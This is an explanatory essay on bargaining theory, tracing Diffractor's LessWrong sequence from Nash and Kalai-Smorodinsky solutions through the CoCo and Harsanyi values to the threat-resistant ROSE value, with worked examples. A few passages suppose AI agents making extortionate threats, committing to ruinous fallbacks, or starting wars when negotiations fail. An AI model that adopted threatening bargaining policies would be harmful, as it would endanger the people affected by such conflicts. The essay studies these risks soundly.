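# The ROSE value and the search for a bargaining rule that does not reward threats

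## Bargaining rules from Nash to the CoCo value, and how they reward threats

The ROSE value (Random-Order Surplus Extraction) is a rule from game theory for dividing the gains from cooperation. It is meant to remove the reward for threats, so that a player who acquires a new way to hurt the others does not get a larger share because of it. An author who writes on the forum LessWrong as Diffractor proposed it in 2022, in the last of four posts on bargaining. The sequence, *Unifying Bargaining*, proves that the classic bargaining rules are cases of a single rule. It then looks for a better one, because the single rule rewards threats, and the reward grows with the harm threatened.

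Bargaining theory describes each player by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the player likes better. The function also covers gambles, so that an even chance between an outcome worth 0 and one worth 10 is worth 5. If Alice multiplies all her numbers by 100, or adds 7 to each, her preferences don't change, and a sensible rule should pick the same outcome as before. Because the scale is arbitrary, nobody can compare a unit of Alice's utility with a unit of Bob's unless something links the two.

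Under *transferable utility*, players can pay each other in money that each of them values linearly, so they can state all their payoffs in dollars. The classic theory begins with the case where they have no money and can only barter.

### Two rules for barter

Suppose Alice and Bob must choose together between two plans. With Alice's payoff first, one plan is worth (0, 10) and the other (10, 4). If they cannot agree, they get (0, 0), the *disagreement point*. They can also choose between the plans by lottery, and by varying the odds they can reach, on average, any point on the line from (0, 10) to (10, 4). That line is the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes from which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Along it, Bob loses 0.6 for each unit Alice gains.

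The usual way to choose a point on the line, which Vanderschraaf reviews in *Bargaining Theory* (2023), is axiomatic: write down the properties a solution ought to have and work out which rule has them. Three properties are close to uncontroversial. The outcome should lie on the frontier, it should not depend on the units in which players report their utilities, and it should treat two players alike if their positions are alike. Diffractor calls an outcome that is neutral in roughly this way "chaa", a nonsense word chosen to keep out human ideas of fairness. Such a point is so distinctive mathematically that aliens would probably find it too. The chaa outcome depends on what each side could get without a deal, not on who needs the money more or who deserves it.

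The three properties still leave many candidates. John Nash's 1950 solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over the disagreement point. In this game the product is a × (10 − 0.6a), where a is Alice's payoff. It is largest at a = 8.33, which leaves Bob with 5. The players get these payoffs by choosing Alice's favourite plan with probability 5/6.

A fourth axiom, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, distinguishes Nash's rule. Under this axiom, deleting options that the players were not going to use does not change the outcome. Suppose every outcome worth more than 7 to Bob disappears, leaving a frontier from (5, 7) to (10, 4). The Nash solution stays at (8.33, 5). Diffractor finds this baffling, because Bob could have offered to give up his extreme options if Alice gave up hers, yet under Nash's rule he can lose them all without changing his payoff.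 The argument for the axiom is that it makes the solution less sensitive to how someone drew up the list of options.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rival solution in 1975. It is the frontier outcome that gives each player the same fraction of their largest possible gain, meaning the most they could gain without leaving the other worse off than at disagreement. Both players' largest gains here are 10, so the solution gives them equal payoffs, (6.25, 6.25). Deleting Bob's best options as before reduces his largest gain to 7 and moves the solution to about (7.69, 5.38), so losing those options does lower his payoff under this rule.

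The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule replaces Nash's fourth axiom with *monotonicity*. Roughly, if the options improve for Bob at given levels of Alice's payoff, and Alice's largest gain stays the same, Bob should not end up worse off. The Nash solution can violate this. For example, in a poorer version of the game, the frontier runs from (0, 10) through (5, 7) to (10, 0), and the Nash solution is (5, 7). Raising the last outcome to (10, 4) restores the original game. Bob can now do at least as well as before at every level of Alice's payoff, but his Nash payoff falls from 7 to 5. His Kalai–Smorodinsky payoff rises from 5.83 to 6.25.

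So Alice would prefer to bargain by Nash's rule and Bob by the other one. Nalebuff (2019) ran into such a conflict in a negotiation of his own, and remarks that when two principles of division lead to different results, each side picks the one that favours it.

### The CoCo value

Most of this disagreement disappears when players can make side payments. Kalai and Kalai (2011) point out in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* that the major two-player solutions then all coincide. Given a fallback, the players do whatever earns the most money in total and split the improvement equally. The remaining problem is finding the right fallback when the game doesn't come with one. Adam and Ehud Kalai's answer is the *CoCo value*, short for cooperative-competitive.

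In their example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between the beach and the airport. With Diffractor's numbers, Alice sells twice as efficiently as Bob, the beach has twice as many customers as the airport, and vendors who pick the same place halve each other's profits.

| Alice | Bob | Payoffs (Alice, Bob) | Half the total | Half of Alice's lead over Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | Beach | 100, 50 | 75 | 25 |
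| Beach | Airport | 200, 50 | 125 | 75 |
| Airport | Beach | 100, 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Airport | Airport | 50, 25 | 37.5 | 12.5 |

The last two columns split the game into two simpler ones. If A and B are the players' payoffs, then A = (A + B)/2 + (A − B)/2, and B = (A + B)/2 + (B − A)/2. The first term is the same for both players, so it describes a game of pure cooperation. The second terms are equal and opposite, so they describe a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Both games have obvious solutions. In the cooperative game, the vendors choose the best cell, worth 125 each. In the zero-sum game, Alice picks the beach because it gives her a bigger lead wherever Bob goes, and Bob also picks the beach because it shrinks her lead. The zero-sum game is therefore worth 25 to Alice and −25 to Bob.

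Alice's CoCo value is therefore 150 and Bob's is 100. They carry out only the cooperative plan, in which Alice sells at the beach, Bob goes to the airport, and Alice pays him 50 for going. The contest at the beach is hypothetical and only determines the size of the payment.

Kalai and Kalai show that theirs is the only solution with five properties:

- *Pareto optimality*: the two values add up to the largest total available.
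- *Payoff dominance*: a player whose payoff is larger than the other's in every cell gets the larger value.
- *Shift invariance*: if a player receives a fixed sum whatever happens, that player's value rises by exactly that sum.
- *Redundant strategies*: adding a move that merely mixes existing moves changes nothing.
- *Monotonicity in strategies*: giving a player an additional move never lowers that player's value.

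The last one sounds harmless. The Kalais reason that an arbiter should not punish a player for revealing more options, because a fuller list raises the total the pair can achieve. They acknowledge that the approach needs binding agreements with side payments, and players who care only about their expected amount of money.

For larger groups, the standard way to divide money is the *Shapley value*: let the players join the group one at a time, give each the amount by which their arrival raises what the group can earn, and average over all orders of joining. If N is the set of n players and v(S) is what a subgroup S can earn, player i receives

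φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all subgroups S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The CoCo value turns out to be a close relative. With two players, the formula gives Alice half of what the pair can earn together, plus half the difference between what each could earn alone. But what the hot-dog vendors can earn "alone" depends on where the other one sets up. The CoCo value settles this by replacing the difference with the result of the contest, a lead of 50 for Alice. Half of 250 plus half of 50 is 150, as before. The same replacement works for any number of players: every possible team fights a hypothetical zero-sum contest against everyone outside it, and a Shapley average of the results fixes what each player gets.

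### One rule behind the others

Diffractor's second post extends the CoCo value to games without money by inventing a currency. It uses the fact that for any point on the Pareto frontier, there are multipliers, called *importance weights*, that give that point the largest weighted sum of utilities among all feasible outcomes. The slope of the frontier determines the weights. In the barter game, Alice gains 1 for every 0.6 that Bob loses, so the weights are 3 for Alice and 5 for Bob, and 3 × Alice + 5 × Bob equals 50 at every point on the line.

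We can treat the weights as prices in an imaginary currency, where a unit of Alice's utility costs 3 coins and a unit of Bob's costs 5. In coins, the players notionally have transferable utility, so the CoCo value applies. The largest total is 50 coins. The contest is a draw because either player can walk away and bring both to zero, so each gets 25 coins. Converting back gives Alice 25/3 ≈ 8.33 and Bob 25/5 = 5, which is the Nash solution.

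On a straight frontier the prices are the same everywhere, so one calculation is enough. On a curved frontier they change from point to point. Diffractor looks for a point where computing the CoCo value in coins at that point's prices, then converting back to utility, gives the same point. The players can reach such a point without paying each other, which is necessary because the coins don't exist. Most points fail this test. Where Bob is doing badly, his weight tends to be low, so a modest number of coins converts into a huge amount of his utility. The CoCo value computed at those prices then lies beyond the frontier, where no combination of actions can take the players.

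In barter games with a fixed disagreement point, the surviving point is always the Nash solution. In games with real money it is the CoCo value. For games in general, as Diffractor found out afterwards, John Harsanyi had published the same solution in 1963, coming from the opposite direction. Harsanyi wanted to extend Nash's rule to games with no given disagreement point and any number of players. In his solution each coalition S prepares a joint strategy for a fight with everyone else, and picks the one that maximises

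(weighted utilities of the members of S) − (weighted utilities of everyone outside S),

with the same weights in every fight. Within each coalition the members then divide what they have by Nash bargaining. Diffractor proved that these conditions are equivalent to the imaginary-currency version with CoCo payoffs inside every coalition. That let the second post take over Harsanyi's proof that a solution exists, which assumes among other things that payoffs are bounded and that the frontier has no corners. With more than two players there may be several solutions. Harsanyi said as much, though Diffractor could not find an actual example in his papers.

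### What a threat earns

Threats enter Harsanyi's expression through the minus sign. Both he and Nash included threats deliberately. In a 1953 paper, Nash had players first choose the strategies they would fall back on if talks failed, knowing that his own solution would then be applied from that point. Kalai and Kalai explain that each player therefore picks the fallback that most improves their own share of the final bargain. In the hot-dog game, these fallbacks put both vendors at the beach, worth (100, 50). Cooperation raises the total from 150 to 250, and splitting the extra 100 equally gives 150 and 100, which is again the CoCo value.

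Now suppose Bob has a button that costs him nothing to press and costs Alice 1,000. He presses it in the contest, because only the difference between the two payoffs matters there, and the fallback becomes (−900, 50). The best joint plan is still for Alice to go to the beach and Bob to the airport, with the button unpressed, for a total of 250. That is 1,100 more than the fallback total, so each player gains 550 over the fallback. Bob's CoCo value is now 600 and Alice's is −350. Alice, who got 150 before Bob had the button, now earns 200 and pays Bob 550 not to press it.

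Diffractor states the general case in the third post, *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*: if you gain an option that you don't care about and that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid, the CoCo value entitles you to $500. A button that does twice the harm earns twice as much. If pressing the button lowered Bob's own payoff by 100, pressing it after talks had failed would only make him worse off, but his CoCo value would still be 550 because the button hurts Alice much more than it hurts him. The button earns him nothing only if pressing it hurts him at least as much as it hurts her.

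Alice's natural reply is to get a button too. If hers is as powerful as Bob's, the two cancel in the contest and the values return to 150 and 100, minus what they spent on the buttons. Each still has a reason to get one, because a player without a button does worse when the other has one.

Not everyone who read the posts agreed that this is a flaw. On one view, the result looks ugly because the players are imagined without empathy, which belongs in their utility functions, and without the agreements that people already live under. The rule could still correctly describe how such players would bargain. This is a fair point about the CoCo value as a description of what ruthless bargainers would settle on, but it has much less force against the complaint in the third post, which is about *adopting* the rule. Players who know that everyone will divide gains by CoCo values have a reason to invent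 nastier ways to hurt each other. Diffractor blames this incentive on the axiom that having more moves never hurts a player.

The incentive is strongest where a player can learn the other's bargaining policy in advance. Suppose Alice and Bob are computer programs that can read each other's source code before they interact, which theorists call an open-source setting. If Alice's code computes CoCo values, Bob can see before spending anything that a button would bring him 500. He builds it for 300 and gains 200, while the pair as a whole loses 300. If her code gives such buttons no weight, he can see that too, and he doesn't build one. Transparency can also hurt Alice, since she can no longer hope that Bob is bluffing if his code shows that he really would press the button.

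The same holds for *acausal* interaction, in which agents never communicate and each acts on a prediction of how the other reasons. A predictable habit of paying then has the same effect as a published one, and it can influence every agent able to predict it, including some that Alice will never hear from.

Diffractor's case against the CoCo value in the third post is about incentives in general, and does not depend on source code or prediction at a distance. Other work considers those settings. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, early artificial general intelligences might take part in high-stakes negotiations and still bargain badly, since they may not be as good at bargaining as they are at other things. Incompatible demands could then lead to a war between great powers, or to one that AI systems start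 very suddenly. If talks do sometimes fail, the fallback matters a great deal, even if nobody meant to carry it out.

The acausal angle comes from readers' comments on the third post. One commenter suggests that the real bargaining takes place between classes of situations, which would make a single deal the wrong unit to study. This bargaining happens through norms, concepts and institutions that are present in all the situations and act as shared adjudicators.

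Another comment poses a bigger problem for Diffractor. The third post dismisses extreme threats because a player makes them only when expecting the other to give in. But under some decision theories, such as updateless decision theory, an agent chooses its whole policy in advance and judges it by how well it does overall. Such an agent might well include a ruinous threat in its policy, and intend to carry it out, because the policy does well whenever the other side yields. The commenter would rather set the disagreement point at whatever actually happens when bargaining breaks down, but notes that if the players always reach agreement, nobody finds out what that is.

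## The two-player ROSE value

Monotonicity in strategies, the axiom that an extra move never lowers a player's value, fails in the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other. If one swerves and the other goes straight, the one who goes straight gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both swerve, each gets 5. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses 90. Suppose Alice's car has no steering wheel and Bob can see this. He swerves, and Alice gets 10. If her car is then fitted with a wheel, Bob can demand that she swerve some of the time, so the extra option has made her worse off. Kalai and Kalai accept that the axiom fails when players act independently.

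Under the CoCo value, by contrast, Alice, who has no steering wheel, has to pay Bob 5 to get out of her way. Only the lead counts in the CoCo value's hypothetical contest, and Bob can hold Alice's lead to zero by driving straight at her. The fallback is then a crash, and splitting the improvement over a crash equally leaves each of them with 5.

Diffractor's third post identifies the mistake in the argument that only the CoCo value satisfies the Kalais' axioms. The argument can be illustrated with the hot-dog game in which Bob has a button that lowers Alice's payoff by 1,000. Suppose an accident has locked Bob into going to the beach and pressing the button, so that Alice can get −900 at best. If Alice then gains an extra option that gives both players their CoCo values, −350 for her and 600 for him, she takes it. Next, Bob gets his other moves back, and by monotonicity his value cannot fall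 below 600. Finally, Alice loses her extra option, which the argument treats as redundant, so neither player's value changes. Bob is therefore entitled to at least 600 in the ordinary game. The same reasoning with the roles reversed entitles Alice to at least −350, and since these add up to the 250 available, no other division is possible.

The mistake is giving Bob his moves back. Alice might well pay a lot to someone whom an accident had left with no choice but to hurt her, but she doesn't have that reason to pay Bob, who could choose not to press the button.

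### A fallback that both players would carry out

Diffractor's repair in the third post keeps the equal split but changes the fallback. In the CoCo contest, Bob chooses a fallback he would not otherwise want, because he expects a deal to follow. If talks sometimes broke down, he would wish he had committed to something else. The repair therefore requires each player's fallback to be the best reply to the other's, which makes the pair of fallbacks a *Nash equilibrium*. A slightly broader version is the *correlated equilibrium*, in which the players follow a shared random signal, such as a traffic light, and neither can gain by disobeying it. Correlated equilibria are much easier to compute, and any mixture of two of them is also a correlated equilibrium.

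Unfortunately, a game usually has many equilibria. In the hot-dog game without the button, both vendors can choose the beach as their fallback, for payoffs of (100, 50), and neither gains by moving. The same is true if Alice takes the beach and Bob the airport, for (200, 50), or if they swap places, for (100, 100). A shared signal can also pick among these three outcomes with any probabilities. Raising the total to 250 and splitting the improvement equally then gives Alice anything from 125 to 200, depending on the fallback, so the vendors still have to argue about which fallback to use.

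Larger groups make this worse, because computing the Shapley value requires knowing what each team can earn against everyone else, and it isn't clear whether the outsiders should act as a single player or separately. Diffractor thought the repair was aimed at the right problem but left far too much unspecified.

The repair also does not answer the objection that updateless agents might really drive straight whenever talks fail. The commenter who raised this objection also pointed out that an equilibrium fallback gives agents an incentive to change their preferences before the talks, so that the equilibrium moves in their favour. The commenter considers this second point weak, because none of these rules gives players a reason to report their preferences honestly anyway.

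### When only one player can act

The fourth post starts again from a simpler case, where Bob chooses among several actions and Alice can only pay him. Suppose Bob owns the plot next to Alice's café and has three possible uses for it.

| Bob's use of the plot | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car park | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Garden | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Scrapyard | −60 | 39 | −21 |

The garden is best for the pair, but Bob would build the car park if the choice were his alone. Under the CoCo value, he threatens the other player with the scrapyard, which would put him 99 ahead of her, and he ends up with 109.50 to her 10.50.

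Diffractor wants a rule that is *continuous*, meaning that tiny changes in preferences have only tiny effects. This rules out ignoring the scrapyard because Bob doesn't want it and splitting the gains over the car park equally. That split gives Alice 50 and Bob 70. But if scrap prices rise a little and the scrapyard's value to Bob increases by 2 to 41, it becomes his favourite, the fallback jumps to (−60, 41), and the equal split gives him 110.50, which moves more than 40 from Alice to Bob.

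The ROSE value has Alice pay Bob just enough to make the garden worth his while. He could get 40 from the car park, so she tops up his 30 from the garden to 40, plus a cent to tip the balance. If U₁ is Alice's payoff and U₂ is Bob's, the values are

Bob: max U₂

Alice: max(U₁ + U₂) − max U₂

which here means 40 for Bob and 80 for Alice. When the scrapyard becomes worth 41 to him, his value rises to 41 and hers falls to 79.

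Diffractor proves that this is the only solution to the one-sided game that satisfies five axioms. First, each player gets at least their maximin payoff, the most they can guarantee whatever the other does. Second, no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Third, adding a duplicate of an existing action changes nothing. Fourth, the values stay the same if Bob gains free buttons that destroy his own or Alice's utility, which Diffractor calls *threat resistance*. The fifth axiom is monotonicity for Bob alone, meaning that having more options never hurts him. There is no obvious reason why it should, since Alice can only pay him.

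The proof builds up Bob's real options from a smaller game whose solution is beyond dispute:

1. Give Bob an artificial option worth exactly (80, 40), together with whichever of his real options leave Alice with 80 or more. In this case that is only the garden. Alice can now guarantee herself 80 by refusing to pay anything, and Bob can guarantee himself 40 by taking the artificial option. The largest total is 120, so the values must be 80 and 40.
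2. Give Bob buttons that destroy any amount of either player's utility, up to some large limit. By threat resistance, the values don't change.
3. Add the car park and the scrapyard. Bob could already produce the same payoffs by taking the artificial option and burning some utility: 60 of Alice's for the car park, or 140 of hers and 1 of his own for the scrapyard. Both are therefore duplicates, and the values still don't change.
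4. Remove the buttons and the artificial option, which leaves the original game. Bob has lost options, so by monotonicity he cannot get more than 40. He can still build the car park, so he cannot get less than 40 either. The total is still 120, and Alice gets the other 80.

The third step works in general because 40 is the most Bob can earn from any action. Every option missing from the small game gives him at most 40 and gives Alice less than 80, so he can always imitate it by destroying something. The proof does not use continuity, though the solution turns out to be continuous. Threat resistance matters most because, without it, the buttons in the second step could increase Bob's share, as they do under the CoCo value.

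### Who moves first

The one-sided case is easy because it is clear who makes offers to whom. In Chicken, both drivers can act, and each can claim to be the one whose choice is already fixed. A driver who intends to go straight can call every protest a threat and refuse to give in to it, and if both drivers reason this way, they will crash.

Thinking further ahead doesn't settle the matter. Suppose Alice acts first and Bob replies. Her choice depends on how she expects him to reply, so Bob can try to influence it by adopting a policy, such as going straight unless she swerves, which in effect makes him the first mover. But his choice of policy depends on how he expects Alice to respond to policies, so she can choose a way of responding to them, and so on without end. At higher levels, both players tend to converge on hurting the other as badly as possible unless the other gives way.

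*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* lists two basic kinds of uncertainty that advanced AI systems may face when choosing how to bargain. They may make commitments without knowing the other side's, and one side may have private information, for instance about who would win a fight.

Diffractor stops the regress at the first level. One player has the *initiative* and commits to a move, and the other chooses the best reply. This is the only level where neither player is trying to extort anything from the other. The player with the initiative assumes that the opponent will maximise their own payoff, and ignores any announcement to the contrary unless it comes with a better offer. An updateless agent that really had committed to a harsh reply would violate this assumption. Diffractor concedes that the assumption doesn't follow from any more basic account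 of how agents behave.

To limit the second player's advantage, the setup lets that player see the probabilities with which the first will choose each move, but not the move itself. Suppose Alice and Bob each call heads or tails, and Alice wins 1 from Bob if the calls match and loses 1 if they don't. She can also pass and win 0.5. If Bob calls first and she hears him, she wins 1 every time. If she goes first and Bob would hear her call, she passes and wins 0.5. The average over the two orders is 0.75, yet Bob could have held his losses to 0.5 by tossing a coin in secret. When Alice can see only that Bob is tossing a coin, she does best to pass, and the value is 0.5 whoever goes first.

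### The surplus each player can extract

Once Alice has committed to a move, Bob is in the same position as the owner of the plot. He has several possible replies, and she can pay him to choose the one that is best for both. The most she can keep is her *extractable surplus*, the largest total that her move allows, minus what Bob could get by replying selfishly. Choosing her best move a, against Bob's possible replies b, she gets

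S₁ = maxₐ [ max_b (U₁ + U₂) − max_b U₂ ].

Bob's surplus S₂ is defined the same way, with the roles reversed. Either player can also commit to a random mixture of moves, and the payoffs are then averages.

Bob then has an offer of his own to make. Alice's best move for extracting surplus may not be part of the best joint plan. He can promise her S₁, plus a cent, if she switches to her part of that plan, and keep whatever is left. If M is the largest joint payoff in the whole game, Alice gets S₁ when she has the initiative and Bob gets M − S₁. When Bob has it, he gets S₂ and she gets M − S₂. The ROSE value is the average of the two cases:

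Alice: M/2 + (S₁ − S₂)/2

Bob: M/2 + (S₂ − S₁)/2

The two-player ROSE value has the same form as the CoCo value, except that the contest is over extractable surplus. Each player looks for a move from which to strike a profitable deal, whereas in the CoCo contest a player gains by reducing the opponent's payoff.

For the hot-dog vendors, the calculation has four cases.

| Committed move | Largest total | Other vendor's best selfish reply | Surplus |
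|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: beach | 250 | 50 | 200 |
| Alice: airport | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Bob: beach | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Bob: airport | 250 | 200 | 50 |

Mixed moves do no better, so S₁ is 200 and S₂ is 100. If Alice has the initiative, she commits to the beach. Bob can earn 50 wherever he goes, so she only has to pay him a cent to go to the airport, which leaves her 200. If Bob has the initiative, he commits to the beach and can pay Alice a cent to go to the airport, which would earn them 100 each. Alice suggests a better deal, in which she takes the beach, he takes the airport, and she tops up his 50 to 100, keeping 150 for herself. Averaged over the two cases, Alice's ROSE value is 175 and Bob's is 75.

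Bob gets less than the 100 he received under the CoCo value. When Alice sells at the beach, he earns 50 wherever he goes, but he can reduce her earnings by 100 by joining her there. The CoCo contest counts that power in full. Under the ROSE value, he gains nothing from it when Alice has the initiative. When Bob has the initiative, the beach is still worth claiming because he can make good money there once Alice agrees to leave.

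### Adding the button

The values stay at 175 and 75 if Bob has the button that lowers Alice's payoff by 1,000, whereas the CoCo value gave Bob 600. If Bob has the initiative and commits to going to the beach and pressing the button, the largest total falls from 200 to −800 and Alice's payoff from her best selfish reply falls from 100 to −900, so the difference is still 100. If Alice has the initiative, her surplus is still 200, because the button doesn't affect what Bob can get by replying selfishly and the best joint plan doesn't involve pressing it.

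The size of the button makes no difference, because pressing it takes the same amount off both terms in the subtraction. Alice gains nothing by building one in reply, and if Bob spent 300 on his, he wasted it. If he enjoys pressing it enough to pay 1 to do so, the values move to 174 and 76. Alice compensates him for giving up a small pleasure, but the harm she would have suffered doesn't affect how much she compensates him.

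This holds only if the threat is *unconditional*, meaning that the button takes the same 1,000 from Alice whatever she does. A threat that spares her if she obeys does not cancel out in the same way.

In Chicken, the ROSE value also gives the expected result, which the CoCo value does not give. If both cars have steering wheels, each driver can extract 10 by committing to go straight, and they end up with 5 each. If Alice's car has no wheel, she can still extract 10, but Bob can extract nothing, so she gets 10 and he gets 0. Having a wheel therefore lowers her value from 10 to 5. The ROSE value breaks the monotonicity axiom because an extra move can hurt a player, though only when the other player has the initiative and she has to reply.

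### The same answer from refusing unfair offers

Diffractor also reaches the same value through a rule that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed for the ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses; if the other refuses, neither gets anything. *Probabilistic Negotiation* explains the rule for a sum of $10. If you think an equal split is fair and somebody offers you $4, you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer, who wanted to keep $6, then expects slightly less than the $5 they would have made by offering you half. If they offer $3, you accept with a probability a little further below 5/7, so they expect even less.

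Always refusing unfair offers would also discourage them. But if the proposer has made an honest mistake about what is fair, refusing loses the whole $10, whereas Yudkowsky's rule loses only about a sixth of it on average.

The vendors can use the same idea when each has a self-serving notion of fairness. Alice thinks it fair for Bob to get the 50 he would get if she had the initiative, and she won't let him have more. By the same reasoning, Bob caps Alice at 150. Apart from enforcing these caps, each destroys as little as possible, so the fallback is (150, 50). They can carry this out if Alice stays at the beach and Bob tosses a coin every morning to choose between the beach and the airport. He earns 50 either way, and she averages 150. Neither could do better by moving, so in this game the fallback is also one of the many equilibria that the third post gave no way to choose between. The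 fallback total is 200, which leaves 50 to gain from cooperating. Splitting that equally gives Alice 175 and Bob 75.

Yudkowsky's rule also has a problem with commitment. One commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* imagines a proposer who fixed a stingy offer before hearing about your probabilities. Your policy can no longer influence the offer, and you have to decide whether to carry out a refusal that will cost you money. The ROSE value avoids the question of who committed first by giving each player the initiative half the time. That is a natural compromise for players who can't agree on the order, but a player who really has committed first may see no reason to accept it.

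The one-sided proof would give the compromise firmer support if it extended to two active players. Diffractor eventually adapted it to that case, but the axioms this required were not obvious enough to be entirely satisfying.

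## More than two players, and bargaining without money

The obvious way to extend the two-player ROSE value to larger groups is to use the method that worked for the CoCo value. This method treats each possible team and everyone outside it as two large players, and works out the surplus the team could extract if it had the initiative. It then puts the results into the Shapley formula, which pays players the average of what they add when they join. Diffractor tried this first and found an example in which one player would do better to refuse the deal.

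### The bomb in the group house

Alice and Bob share a house with a bomb, which counts as a third player. The bomb's payoff is 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't, so somebody has to put a dollar into it to compensate it for not exploding. Diffractor doesn't specify the other payoffs, so suppose Alice and Bob each value the house at $100 and get nothing if it blows up. The best joint plan is then to keep the house standing, for a total payoff of 199.

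The bomb's contribution depends on when it joins. If it joins first, it adds 0, because on its own it can explode. If it joins last, it also adds 0, because Alice and Bob could already extract the full 199 by paying it a dollar. But if it joins second, for example after Alice, it adds −1. Without the bomb, Alice could extract 100, because Bob and the bomb would keep the house standing for their own benefit and earn 99 of the 199 between them. With the bomb on her team, she faces only Bob, who would earn 100, so the team can extract 99.

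In a house with n players, including the bomb, the same thing happens at every position except the first and the last, so the bomb's Shapley value is −(n − 2)/n. Diffractor does not give this formula but notes that the value is slightly above −1, which is right for a large house. With three players the value is −1/3, so the bomb receives 67 cents of its dollar. Exploding would give it 0, so it explodes, and Alice and Bob lose $100 each to save about 17 cents each.

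The team with the bomb must pay the whole dollar itself, so almost every team is better off without the bomb, even though all of them need it not to explode.

### Ranking the players

Diffractor's fix replaces the two opposing teams with a random ranking of all the players, from most initiative to least. Each player claims the extra surplus available at their rank.

Suppose the ranking is Alice, Bob, Carol. Once Alice and Bob have committed to their moves, Carol would choose her best reply, so they have to pay her at least what that would earn her. The rest of the joint payoff is the surplus that Alice and Bob can extract together. But after Alice commits, Bob could instead choose a move that suits himself and extract what he can from Carol without helping Alice. Alice has to match that too, so she commits to the move that leaves her the most after paying them both, and that amount is her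 claim.

Bob then promises Alice her claim if she switches to the best plan for the two of them, and he keeps the rest of the surplus they can extract from Carol. Carol then promises Alice and Bob their claims if they switch to the best plan for all three, and she keeps what remains.

In general, number the players by rank from 1 to n. Let μ be the moves to which the players ranked above b have committed, and let V(a:b | μ) be what players a to b can then claim together. For the last player,

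V(a:n | μ) = max_ν (Uₐ + … + Uₙ),

and for every other b,

V(a:b | μ) = max_ν [ V(a:b+1 | μ, ν) − V(b+1:b+1 | μ, ν) ],

where ν is player b's own move. Moves can again be random mixtures. The subtracted term is the price of getting player b+1 to cooperate. The value of rank b is

max_μ V(1:b | μ) − max_μ V(1:b−1 | μ),

with the second term equal to 0 for the top rank. A player's ROSE value is the average of these amounts over all n! rankings. With two players, the formula gives S₁ and M − S₁, as before.

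Applied to the house, the definition gives the following values.

| Ranking | Alice | Bob | Bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb, Alice, Bob | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| Alice, bomb, Bob | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| Alice, Bob, bomb | 100 | 99 | 0 |

In the other three rankings, Alice and Bob swap places. In every case, one of them pays the full dollar, so the bomb does not explode. On average, Alice and Bob get 99.50 each.

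Diffractor reached these equations partly by trial and error. One test was that adding a player who has a single move and always gets 0 should not affect anyone else. It exposed a mistake in the first version for four players, but the failed Shapley version passes it as well. The case for the definition therefore rests on the properties that Diffractor proved for it:

- *Efficiency*: the values add up to the largest joint payoff in every ranking.
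- *Continuity*: small changes in payoffs cause proportionately small changes in the values, though the factor grows with the number of players, probably exponentially.
- *Symmetry*: players in interchangeable positions get the same value once all rankings are averaged.
- *Maximin*: no player gets less than they could guarantee alone, whatever their rank.
- *Resistance to unconditional threats*: free buttons that destroy other players' utility change nothing, even if some players have much stronger buttons than others.
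- *A cap*: nobody gets more than their own highest payoff in the game before side payments.

The cap is the oddest of these. Suppose Alice can do something worth a million dollars to Bob at no cost to herself, and nothing else is at stake. Her ROSE value is 0, since a cent is enough to persuade her, whereas the CoCo value would give her half a million. Diffractor was not sure how to interpret the cap, and it causes a problem when the players have no money.

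### The gap in the existence proof

For games without money, Diffractor uses the imaginary currency from the second post but replaces CoCo values with ROSE values. A point on the frontier is an equilibrium if this procedure leads back to it.

The fourth post proves that such equilibria exist for any rule of this type that meets certain conditions. The ROSE value fails the condition on players with zero weight. Dividing coins by the weight converts them into utility, so if a player with zero weight still has a positive number of coins, the utility grows without limit as the weight approaches 0. This puts it far beyond the frontier, so the proof can rule out weights near 0. To make sure that such players have coins, the proof lets everyone give others tiny benefits, then shrinks these benefits to zero at the end.

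A Shapley-type rule gives a player coins for the benefits they bring to a team. Under the ROSE value, the others pay only the minimum needed to get them, which falls to 0 as the player's weight does. The conversion then becomes 0 divided by 0, and the proof no longer works. Diffractor expected most of the proof to still hold but left fixing it as an open problem.

### Barter between two players

In two-player barter games, a direct calculation avoids the problem. Let a₁ be the most Alice can get without leaving Bob worse off than at disagreement, and a₂ the most Bob can get on the same terms. At a frontier point (x, y) with positive weights w₁ and w₂, the total is w₁x + w₂y coins. If Alice has the initiative, she demands her best acceptable outcome and claims w₁a₁ coins. If Bob has it, he claims w₂a₂. Alice's ROSE value is therefore

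(w₁x + w₂y)/2 + (w₁a₁ − w₂a₂)/2.

For (x, y) to be an equilibrium, this has to equal the w₁x coins that the point already gives her, which simplifies to

w₁(a₁ − x) = w₂(a₂ − y).

At such a *ROSE point*, both players fall short of their best acceptable payoffs by the same number of coins. The Nash solution instead equalises their gains over the disagreement payoffs d₁ and d₂, so its condition is w₁(x − d₁) = w₂(y − d₂).

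In the barter game with a frontier from (0, 10) to (10, 4), the weights are 3 and 5 and each player can get at most 10. The ROSE condition, 3(10 − x) = 5(10 − y), gives (5, 7). This game, which Diffractor does not use, shows how differently the two rules respond when Bob's disagreement payoff changes and Alice's stays at 0.

| Bob's disagreement payoff | Nash solution | ROSE point |
|---|---|---|
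| 0 | (8.33, 5) | (5, 7) |
| 3 | (5.83, 6.5) | (5, 7) |
| 6 | (3.33, 8) | (3.33, 8) |

If Alice finds a way to reduce Bob's disagreement payoff from 3 to 0, she gains 2.5 under Nash's rule and nothing at the ROSE point. Bob gets 4 even from Alice's favourite plan, so a disagreement payoff below 4 doesn't limit what she can demand. If his disagreement payoff were 6, he would reject that plan, and the most she could get would be 6.67. Reducing his disagreement payoff from 6 to 4 would raise her share from 3.33 to 5 under both rules. The ROSE point is thus independent of the disagreement point only while neither player's best outcome depends on it.

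### Better than tossing a coin

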